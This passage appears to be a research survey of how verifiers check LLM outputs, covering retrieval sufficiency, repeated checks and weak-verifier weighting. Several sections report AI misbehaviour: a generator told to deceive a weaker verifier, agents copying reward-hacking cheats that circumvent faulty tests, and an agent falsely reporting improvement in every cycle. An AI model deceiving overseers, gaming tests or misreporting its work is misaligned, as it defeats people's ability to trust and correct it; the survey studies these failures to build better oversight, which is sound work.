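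A separate verifier seems to help. When Sonnet played both roles in a single reply, its high-confidence answers were 83.9% accurate, about the same as with a separate verifier. But 70.3% of the answers it withheld were also correct, so its verdicts were much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

### When the verifier is out of its depth

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a later paper by the same researchers (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), counts how often the exchange accepted correct and wrong initial answers without revision. It uses the 93.5% run for GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of specialist knowledge.

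| Generator and verifier | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 0.52 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 0.50 | 97.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | −0.07 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 0.37 | 59.0% |

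On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. Its high-confidence answers were right 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the rest. The difference could be chance, but either way the "high-confidence" label gave no reason to trust an answer more. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. The stronger pair did much better, but 41% of its high-confidence answers were still wrong.

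Detecting this collapse means comparing the accuracy of accepted and withheld answers, which requires knowing which answers are correct. A developer therefore needs labelled questions of the same difficulty as those the pipeline will face. Sedoc and colleagues describe the collapse as a warning sign that needs no answer key, but the later paper acknowledges that detecting it requires one.

Even a weak verifier can have high precision when the generator is very good. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Flash-Lite as verifier reached 97.3% precision, but 90.7% of the other answers were also correct. The exchange withheld 81 of the generator's 190 correct answers.

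### A generator told to defend a wrong answer

In these tests, the generator argued for the answer it thought was right. Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest generator. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one, without telling Haiku, the verifier. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 cases, a difference that could easily be chance.

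All 30 accepted answers counted as high-confidence because the generator never revised them. Refusing to revise is a reasonable sign of confidence in an honest generator, but a dishonest one can fake it without penalty.

Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (7 of 47, or 15%) than of its deliberate ones (6% to 9%). Honest mistakes probably come from harder questions, where the verifier is also more likely to be wrong, but 47 cases are too few to be sure. These rates are encouraging, but they cover only two sets of instructions, and nobody trained the generator to fool this verifier. The earlier experiments on training against a judge produced far higher false acceptance rates.

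Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that choosing some checks at random is a stronger defence. Suppose a generator claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a complete list of 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one, checking a randomly chosen requirement against the records has at least a 1% chance of exposing the problem, however persuasive the generator is. A question prompted by the generator's last reply has no guaranteed minimum chance, because the generator can steer the conversation away from the problem. The verifier can still ask follow-up questions, but only checks with a known chance of finding an error count towards the guarantee.

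### When other agents can see the exchange

In a team of AI agents, a verdict can influence agents whose work the verifier hasn't judged yet. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

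Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. They may have copied the cheat partly because the record showed them working code, but the "accepted" label also mattered. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

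Good verdicts gave only partial protection, because agents still learned from rejected work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent false acceptance rate, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. A sensible precaution, which Vaid has not tested, is to keep rejected work out of the shared record, much as removing a failed answer from the prompt can help a generator start over.

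Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The choice of model may matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

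Having agents criticise one another's work doesn't reliably make a team safer either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000, but meeting both targets was impossible on the test data.

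Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The goals conflict, so a lower figure partly reflects a different tradeoff, but the researchers treat the single agent's choice as the standard.

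They then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's part before it counted as finished. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another programmer or the manager. In some versions, they told the reviewer to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility, where everyone assumes a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the failures they found.

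In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. The reviewers could also block unsafe work, but only one part at a time, and they could not fix problems themselves.

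## How a verifier decides that the evidence is sufficient

Suppose a user asks who was born first, Charles Babbage or Ada Lovelace, and a search returns three passages. The first gives Babbage's date of birth as December 1791, the second describes Lovelace's notes on his Analytical Engine, and the third describes their friendship. Every passage is relevant, but the set is insufficient because none gives Lovelace's date of birth. A verifier that rated each passage separately would miss this gap.

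A generator would probably still answer "Babbage" correctly, because it learned Lovelace's date in training. But evidence is sufficient only if it justifies the answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. This matters most when what the model learned in training is wrong or out of date. After each search, the pipeline therefore has to decide whether to answer, search again or abstain.

### One judgement on the whole set

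The simplest method is to ask a model whether the evidence is enough. Joren and colleagues introduced a sufficient-context rater that does this in 2024. A strong model labels whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question, and the pipeline combines that label with the generator's confidence in its own answer to decide whether to abstain. The rater gives one label for the whole text and doesn't have to point to each fact that the answer needs. If a question requires comparing dates for two people, a text that names both but gives only one date looks nearly complete, so the rater can easily miss that the other date is absent.

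Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, measured how often systems answer without enough evidence. They used questions that need facts from several passages, leaving out any that the models could answer from memory. For each question, they made an unanswerable version by deleting the passages that state one of the necessary facts and searching the remaining documents for other copies of it. The system should answer the original and abstain on the unanswerable version, so always abstaining scores 50%.

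| System | Twins answered (2WikiMultiHopQA) | Twins answered (MuSiQue) | Right decisions (2WikiMultiHopQA) | Right decisions (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, a model trained to search | 90.4% | 81.5% | 38.2% | 32.1% |
| One search, with the rater's label and the generator's confidence | 24.8% | 18.2% | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| Search-R1, keeping its answer only if the rater accepts the evidence | 5.2% | 8.8% | 78.0% | 62.1% |
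| Zhang and Sun's requirement-directed search | 8.2% | 7.6% | 78.7% | 60.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rater in these tests, did better overall than the Babbage example suggests. It let through only 5% to 9% of the twins when it rated the evidence from Search-R1's longer searches. With the small Qwen3-8B as the rater, the share rose to 10% and 13%. The generator's confidence seems to be the weaker part of the original method. In 12 of 13 further settings with a single search, the rater's label alone led to better decisions than the label combined with confidence.

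Search-R1 answered most of the twins because nobody trained it to abstain, but other models have the same problem. An ordinary model prompted to search step by step answered 83% of the twins on one set and 67% on the other. In *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide whether a software change needed new documentation, and write it if so. In 33.1% of 1,267 audited submissions, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. When no update was needed, the agents left the documentation alone 29% to 86% of the time.

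### Matching a list of claims

A verifier is less likely to overlook a gap if it has a list of what to look for. In *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026), a language model reads only the question and writes one claim for each step of the reasoning. For the Babbage question, the two claims would be that a source gives Babbage's date of birth and that a source gives Lovelace's. After each search, a small trained verifier compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. It keeps the best label so far for each claim, and the search stops when every claim has a match.

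Roh and Han tested HALT with a three-billion-parameter search agent on up to 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Without HALT, the agent used its whole search budget on 78% to 88% of questions. HALT cut the number of searches by 18% on HotpotQA, 17% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2% on MuSiQue, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. When the claims came from the benchmarks' own annotations, the reductions were 45%, 37% and 20%. But the agent answered only 8% to 31% of questions correctly without HALT, so preserving its accuracy is not a demanding test.

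Requiring every claim to match is essential. With a looser rule that stopped at the first matched claim, 77% of HotpotQA searches ended after one round. Stopping after one match is the mistake in the Babbage example, where one date is easy to find and the other is missing.

The larger, seven-billion-parameter agent had the opposite problem and stopped too early. On 51% of HotpotQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, it stopped before the evidence matched all the annotated claims. When Roh and Han made it continue on those HotpotQA questions until all the claims were matched or the budget ran out, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Extra searching alone doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy rose by 26.2 points where the search eventually found all the evidence and by 2.7 points where it did not.

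HALT decides when to stop searching, not whether to answer. If the claims never all match, the agent uses up its budget and answers anyway. Zhang and Sun adapted it to abstain in that case, and their version answered only 1% to 2% of the twins but also only 2% to 7% of the answerable questions. It used a different model and gave the verifier different inputs, so these figures may understate what HALT can do.

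### Support, refutation or not enough

HALT checks only whether the evidence supports an answer, but evidence can also contradict one. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) labels a proposed answer "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". With both dates available, "Babbage" is supported and "Lovelace" is refuted, but with only Babbage's date, either answer is labelled "insufficient". The pipeline returns only supported answers. A refuted answer needs correcting, while one labelled "insufficient" needs more evidence.

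A small model first compares the answer with each passage and estimates the probability that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. There are two obvious ways to combine these estimates, and both can go wrong. Taking the strongest support lets one promising passage hide a missing fact. Averaging lets several neutral passages dilute a clear contradiction. SURE-RAG instead gives a simple statistical classifier several summaries of the whole set, including the strongest support and refutation, the amount of disagreement between passages, and how uncertain the retrieval was. The pipeline then calculates:

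score = probability of "supported" − β × uncertainty

The constant β sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The pipeline returns an answer only if the label is "supported" and the score is above a threshold.

Qiu and colleagues built a test of 4,026 examples from HotpotQA by removing necessary passages, replacing them with irrelevant ones or altering the answer. The table gives the average F1 across the three labels.

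| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Strongest signal from any passage | 0.595 |
| Counting shared words | 0.610 |
| Average over passages | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o as judge (438 examples) | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.837 |
| One trained model reading all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

Considering the passages as a set clearly helped, but the evidence for SURE-RAG's particular formula is weaker. The retrieval scores partly reflected how the researchers built the test, and without those scores SURE-RAG did worse than a single model that read everything at once. Counting shared words also beat one of the pooling methods, so the test can partly be solved without understanding the passages.

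The ranking reversed on HaluBench, whose answers are more natural and sometimes contain unsupported content. GPT-4o detected bad answers with an F1 of 0.739, compared with 0.334 for SURE-RAG. The answers were longer and covered unfamiliar subjects, and the dataset does not distinguish refuted answers from unsupported ones. Developers should therefore be cautious about using a small verifier trained on constructed gaps to screen ordinary answers.

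### Deriving sufficiency by rules

SURE-RAG scores each passage separately before combining the results, so it can't follow a chain in which one passage explains why another matters. To find when someone's mother died, for example, a system first has to find out who she was. Zhang and Sun's requirement-directed search, called Certify, handles such chains explicitly:

1. A language model breaks the question into requirements, each a single fact to look up or a conclusion to draw from earlier facts. It sees only the question.
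2. The system searches for one requirement at a time and inserts what it has already found. Once it knows the mother's name, it searches for her date of death.
3. A model judges whether a passage states the required fact. A further check tests whether the passage is about the right person or thing, usually by comparing its title with the requirement.
4. A program applies rules such as "Babbage's date and Lovelace's date together give the order of birth" until nothing new follows. If the rules produce a final answer, the evidence is sufficient.
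5. The program removes every passage that the answer doesn't need, and the generator answers from the rest. If a fact is still missing after the allowed searches, the system abstains and names it.

The fourth step is called Horn closure, after a simple form of logical rule. Each rule keeps its conditions together, whereas many systems store only links between pairs of facts. For example, a link from each date to the order of birth doesn't record whether both dates are needed or either is enough. Zhang and Sun proved that a system with only such links can't distinguish these cases.

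In the twins where the researchers could trace the gap, Certify identified the deleted requirement 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for choosing at random. The pipeline can then search for the missing item or tell the user about it. Removing unnecessary passages from the retrieved set also raised the generator's accuracy from 56.7% to 80.0% on the originals that Certify answered.

The rules account for little of Certify's accuracy. When a language model made the final decision from the same table of accepted facts, it scored 75.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 61.0% on MuSiQue, while the rules scored 78.7% and 60.4%. Most of the advantage seems to come from searching for each fact separately and recording which passage states it. The rules are still useful because they need no further model call and a person can inspect the result.

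Certify also has two drawbacks. It made 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with four for Search-R1. It was also more cautious, and on MuSiQue it correctly answered only 30.8% of the answerable questions, while Search-R1 answered 47.2%. Half of the questions in the paired test were unanswerable, which favours caution. Zhang and Sun calculated that Certify makes better decisions than Search-R1 alone once the share of unanswerable questions passes a threshold, which ranges from 1% to 19% depending on the dataset. A developer who already has a capable search agent could get similar accuracy more simply by adding a strong rater, as the third row of the first table shows.

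Most of the remaining errors came from passages about the wrong person or thing, often one with a similar name. A grading model found at least one false link in 52% to 77% of the twins that Certify answered. The problem was worse with 21 million Wikipedia passages to search. Without the title check, Certify then made the right decision 46% to 50% of the time. The check raised this to between 50% and 64%, but on MuSiQue Certify still did no better than always abstaining.

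### When the list of requirements is wrong

Certify's guarantee that accepted evidence is sufficient holds only if the requirements are correct and the accepted passages state the required facts. If the list of requirements for the Babbage question left out Lovelace's date of birth, the rules could accept Babbage's date alone. The later steps would not reveal the omission, since they only check what is on the list.

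Roh and Han tested a more extreme error by giving HALT the claims from a different question. HALT should then almost never have matched every claim. The share of searches it stopped fell from 59.1% to 3.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 67.6% to 19.6% on HotpotQA. The drop shows that HALT uses the claims, but for nearly one in five HotpotQA questions, the verifier still found evidence for every claim from another question.

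Ordinary mistakes in generated lists more often make the verifier too strict. For the seven-billion-parameter agent, replacing the annotated claims with generated ones reduced how often the verifier signalled a stop from 51.0% to 19.2% on HotpotQA and from 23.8% to 2.6% on MuSiQue. When none of the generated claims was about the right subject, HALT never stopped the search. These failures resemble those of the generated verifiers that rejected valid solutions by enforcing conditions the task did not contain.

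A list can also be too rigid. Zhang and Sun used logic puzzles in which several rules could establish the same fact. A plan limited to one route per fact, chosen before reading the evidence, missed 20.6% of the provable answers, while a program that considered every route missed none. The program had the puzzles' exact rules, but a system rarely has such rules for an ordinary question.

For short factual questions, model-written lists of requirements seem good enough. Certify's decisions were about as accurate with requirements written from the question alone as with the benchmark's annotations (68.7% against 68.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 57.3% against 55.9% on MuSiQue). The wording of these questions makes their requirements fairly clear. None of these studies tests a question with no obvious list of requirements, such as whether a company is a good investment.

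### The cost of checking after every search

A verifier that checks after every search rereads a growing pile of evidence, often only to conclude that something is still missing. *CoVeR* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses a cheap calculation to skip the obvious cases. A fixed model turns each claim and each retrieved sentence into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each claim, the system then calculates:

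gap = 1 − highest similarity to any retrieved sentence

If the largest gap is above 0.16, the system skips the verifier and searches again. Otherwise, it calls the verifier and follows its verdict.

One question was which film's director died earlier, *Remember the Day* or *Cast Up by the Sea*. The first two searches found only the director of *Remember the Day*, Henry King, who died in 1982. The largest gap was 0.18, so the system skipped both checks. The third search found that John Gavin had directed *Cast Up by the Sea*, which reduced the gap to 0.13. The verifier then confirmed that the evidence was complete.

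CoVeR skipped 62.2% of verifier calls on HotpotQA and 67.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with accuracy within 0.3 points of calling the verifier every time. It skipped 93% on MuSiQue, but the verifier rarely ended the searching there, so skipping almost every call was harmless. Skipping calls can also lead to extra searches, up to half a search per question on average, so the method saves money only if verifier calls are expensive relative to searches.

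Similarity can't replace the verifier because it measures whether evidence is relevant, not whether it is sufficient. A sentence about a film's plot may be close to a claim about its director without naming the director. The similarity score ranked a claim that the evidence covered above one that it didn't 68% to 76% of the time. When Roh and Han used similarity alone to stop the search, with a threshold set to be as safe as the verifier, the search never stopped. Similarity also couldn't catch the trained verifier's mistakes, probably because evidence that misleads the verifier tends to be close to the claim.

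### Giving a best answer or abstaining

*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a pipeline can respond when further searching is no longer worthwhile. It can "stop" and give the best answer the evidence allows, or "abstain" and give no answer because the evidence is inadequate. A tentative answer may suit a casual question, but not one where the user will act on the answer without checking it.

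BeliefRAG first checks whether passages conflict or seem unreliable. If so, it removes the bad ones, rewrites the query and searches for replacements. Otherwise, it answers if it estimates at least a 50% chance of being right. Below 50%, it searches again when one more search has at least a 10% chance of making the question answerable, and it rewrites the query first if the last search found little new. It stops or abstains only when another search doesn't seem worthwhile.

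The 50% rule relies on an estimate of whether the generator will answer correctly, not whether the evidence is sufficient. The generator can also draw on its memory, so BeliefRAG could answer the Babbage question with only one date. That is reasonable if the user wants the most likely answer, but not if the sources have to justify it.

Pu tested the method on 100 questions from each of six sets. It scored 0.572 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.555 for a fixed schedule of searches, and used 39% fewer tokens. Accuracy on the questions that need several facts fell from 68% to 63% when the system removed weak passages without replacing them. The overlap score doesn't show whether the system abstained at the right times, since an empty answer has no overlap to measure. The estimates were less reliable on web snippets than on Wikipedia, so they need checking on the sources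 that the pipeline will use.

A pipeline can also keep only part of an answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, broke finished answers into claims and removed those that scored below a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to aim for a chosen level of reliability. Without filtering, 65.3% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, were fully supported. With a 95% target, only 17.2% of answers still contained any claims after filtering, and 89.1% of those were fully supported.

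By convention, an empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. About 98% of the filtered answers would therefore count as supported, mostly because they are blank. A developer should report how many answers are not blank alongside how many are supported.

The filter removed so much for two reasons. First, each calibration sample had only 30 answers, so the 95% target put the threshold at the highest score of any unsupported claim in the sample. A single high-scoring unsupported claim could therefore raise the threshold enough to remove most supported claims. Second, the score multiplied a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim. This measured relevance, so it could not reliably separate supported claims from unsupported ones that used similar words. A score based on a verifier's judgement of whether the passage supports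 the claim might keep more claims at the same target, though Rehman and Yeh did not test one.

### Reading the source or reading the generator's account

The passages the verifier has read so far came from outside the generator, but an agent that changes software or runs a business process often provides its own account of what happened, such as "all tests passed". A list of requirements doesn't help much if the only evidence for each item is the agent's own report that it was done.

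Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a pilot with an agent that repeatedly tried to improve a product. A user simulator that the agent could not access measured whether each change helped. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the loop relied on these reports, it accepted every change, and the product ended up 19% below the best version it had reached.

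A stronger judge did not solve the problem. It read the whole product, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but 44% of the cycles it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the product itself showed whether the work had succeeded, the same judge accepted no cycles that made things worse. This supports Park and Choi's explanation that the judge lacked information, although the pilot was small and its users were simulated.

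The agent benefited even without seeing detailed measurements. When the evaluator used the simulator's results but gave the agent only an accept-or-reject verdict, the final outcome was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the full figures. At least in this pilot, an accurate verdict mattered more than detailed feedback.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that gathers such evidence itself. It receives the task, the agent's record, the final answer and a copy of the files the agent left behind. One model lists the claims in the agent's work. Another works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard to "the provided tests pass". A critic then looks for ways the list of requirements is too weak or too strict, the two faults described above.

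Other models propose checks, run them and review the results. They can inspect files or run programs in the copied environment. Each requirement specifies whether the agent's record is enough evidence or the verifier has to examine the files. An ordinary program, not a language model, calculates the final verdict. If the only evidence for the outcome is the agent's record, the program returns "unverified", even if the record looks complete.

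Sun and colleagues compared this verifier with a judge that read only the transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Luna for both. Each had to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each command-line task. It received credit for a task if any attempt it ranked first, or tied for first, was successful. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the verifier received credit for 30 and the transcript judge for 24. This scoring probably favoured the verifier, because its few verdict levels produce more ties than the judge's numerical scores. The published result for a different transcript judge on the same attempts corresponds to about 28 of the 36, so the verifier's advantage may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

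## How many checks to require before accepting

If a verifier's mistakes are partly random, a pipeline can run it several times and accept only answers that pass every time. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied this rule to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One model writes a proof, improves it, and checks it step by step using a second prompt, listing critical errors and gaps in its justification. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row. If a check finds a fault, the model revises the proof and the count starts again.

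The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). The same models had earned 21% to 38% of the points when they chose the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates, but they report that it seldom missed a critical error.

A later test produced much worse results. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 olympiad problems, 18 of them new. A run ended without a proof after ten failed checks in a row or 30 rounds, and the pipeline repeated runs, up to 100 per problem, until one returned a proof. It returned proofs for 28 problems, but human experts awarded only 52 of the 210 available points (24.8%). A complete proof earns seven points, so at most seven of the 28 proofs were complete. The rule requiring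 five passes therefore had a precision of at most 25%.

### What five independent passes would be worth

In theory, five passes should be strong evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that each pass multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio if the checks make their mistakes independently:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of correct answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

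Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The odds that an answer is correct start at 1 to 1, and each pass multiplies them by 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. One pass gives a precision of 77%. Five passes bring the odds to about 412 to 1, a precision of 99.8%.

The same formula gives the number of passes needed for a target. Reaching 99% takes four passes in this example, but six if only 10% of the generator's answers are correct.

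In their work on interactive proofs, Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to checks of different strengths. The verifier needs an upper limit on the chance that a wrong answer passes each check. Each pass multiplies the evidence by the inverse of that limit, and the verifier accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a wrong answer. It rejects if a check fails or the rounds run out. With a limit of 30% for every check and a δ of 1%, four passes are enough.

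But the limit has to hold for every wrong answer, including one that has already passed several checks. Repeated checks by the same language model are unlikely to meet that condition.

### What happens when the checks share errors

Different judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, and five runs of the same judge are even more alike. Huang and Yang also ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's outputs less varied, so their five checks may have been less independent than usual.

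In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out how this affects precision. In his model, each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check. Some are easy to catch, others nearly always pass, and those in a blind spot always pass.

In the same example, suppose 5% of the wrong answers fall in a blind spot, meaning the verifier never catches them. If it still accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, it accepts about 26% of the others. Of 1,000 wrong answers, 300 pass the first check, 116 pass two, 67 pass three, 55 pass four and 51 pass five. The fifth check removes very few because 50 of the 55 wrong answers that reach it are in the blind spot.

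The table compares precision in three cases: independent errors, the 5% blind spot, and an example from Han in which some wrong answers are much more likely to pass than others, but none is certain to pass.

| Passes required | Independent errors | 5% blind spot | Widely varying chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
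| 10 | 99.999% | 95.2% | 98.2% |

All three verifiers look identical after one check. After five, a developer who assumes the checks are independent would expect about one in 400 accepted answers to be wrong, but with either of the other two verifiers the actual rate is about one in 20.

With a blind spot, extra checks eventually stop helping. If a share b of the wrong answers always pass, then:

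highest possible precision = share correct ÷ (share correct + b × share wrong)

In the example, the ceiling on precision is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 95.2%. A less accurate generator lowers it. If only 20% of the generator's answers are correct, the same blind spot limits precision to 83%.

Shared errors probably explain part of the poor result on the 30 olympiad problems, but the number of attempts matters too. Even if the checks' errors were independent and each check accepted 30% of wrong proofs, a wrong proof would have a 0.24% chance of passing five checks. If the generator submitted 100 different wrong proofs for a problem, the chance that at least one passed all five would be 22%. The pipeline made up to 100 runs, and each could submit several versions. The number of passes required for acceptance should therefore rise with the number of attempts the pipeline allows.

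### The cost of rejecting correct answers

The examples so far assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If each check rejects 10% of correct answers at random, 59% pass five checks and only 19% pass sixteen. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a system that accepts a proof only if every run accepts it, so another run can add an objection but never remove one. The paper treats the number of runs as an adjustable setting, since more runs catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs.

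False rejections lead to extra attempts in a pipeline that can generate new answers. Han's formulas show that they can reduce both throughput and precision, although he says that in this case they reduce only throughput. Precision can fall because random false rejections keep removing correct answers while the wrong answers in the blind spot keep passing. The next table adds a 10% false rejection rate to the blind-spot example.

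| Passes required | Precision | Answers generated per acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 92.3% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 92.0% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 5.0 |
| 16 | 78.8% | 8.5 |

Precision peaks at four passes. Requiring sixteen passes gives only slightly higher precision than a single check and takes five times as many answers. In one of Han's examples, the verifier accepts an average of 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, with both rates varying between answers. Precision in that example peaks at 78.7% after five passes and falls to 62.3% after twenty.

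This decline occurs only if the false rejections are at least partly random. If the verifier always rejects the same 10% of correct answers, the first check removes them and later checks reject no more correct answers.

A strict rule can still work well when the pipeline has plenty of compute and a good verifier. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that entered the 2026 olympiad. In the first round, the system wrote 384 proofs for each problem, and two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times. A full first round therefore took 6,144 judgements per problem. The system accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgements gave it full marks. If no proof qualified, it revised the best ones and judged the new versions. It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required.

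### Measuring how much the checks overlap

Han suggests a simple way to measure the overlap. The developer collects wrong answers from the pipeline's own generator and runs the verifier twice on each. If f is the false acceptance rate, then:

correlation = (share accepted both times − f²) ÷ (f × (1 − f))

A correlation of zero means that the first verdict doesn't help predict the second, and a correlation of one means that the two verdicts always match. If f is 30%, two independent checks would both accept 9% of the wrong answers. If both checks instead accept 15.3%, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or 0.3.

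However, the correlation alone doesn't show how high precision can go. In Han's example with widely varying chances, the correlation is 0.3 and precision can keep rising towards 100%. In the blind-spot example, the correlation is only 0.12, but precision can never exceed 95.2%. A developer who checked only the correlation would pick the verifier with the blind spot because its correlation is lower.

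Detecting a true blind spot takes many verdicts per answer. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted 10% of the wrong answers and another that accepted those same answers 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91% and the second 100%, but the two were barely distinguishable with five verdicts per answer. With 50, they could be told apart.

The difference hardly matters for a pipeline that requires only five passes, because an answer with a 97% chance of passing each check still passes all five 86% of the time. A developer who plans to require five passes can run all five checks on a few hundred known wrong answers instead of estimating the correlation. The share of those answers that passes all five is the rule's false acceptance rate.

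Han tested his methods only on data simulated from his own model. Using estimates from eight verdicts per answer, he predicted a precision of 95.4% after five passes, and the true value was 95.3%. This shows that the calculation works when the model is right, but not how closely real verifiers follow the model.

If the overlap is large, Han recommends using the budget for a different kind of check, such as a tool, another source of evidence or a model from another family, rather than running the same verifier again.

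### Weighting many weak verifiers

Adding different verifiers means deciding how much to trust each one. If all of them must accept, the worst verifier can block good answers, while a plain average weights it the same as the best. Learning the right weights normally takes thousands of labelled answers.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of the answers are correct. Verifiers A and B each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, while verifier C accepts 60% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. All three accept 60% of answers overall, so their pass rates don't show that C is useless.

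How often verifiers agree helps reveal their accuracy. Two unrelated verifiers with these pass rates would both accept 36% of answers. A and B both accept 45%, because they respond to whether the answer is correct. A and C both accept 36%, as unrelated verifiers would. With enough verifiers, Weaver can estimate each one's error rates by finding the values that best fit the agreement between every pair.

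Weaver then combines the verdicts using the odds calculation above. An acceptance from A multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 3, a rejection from A divides them by 7, and C's verdict doesn't change them. Before this step, Weaver converts every score to accept or reject and drops the least reliable verifiers. It needs labels for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the generator is right.

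Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four maths, science and knowledge tests. They used 33 verifiers, a mix of language-model judges and reward models.

| How the pipeline chose its answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
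| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

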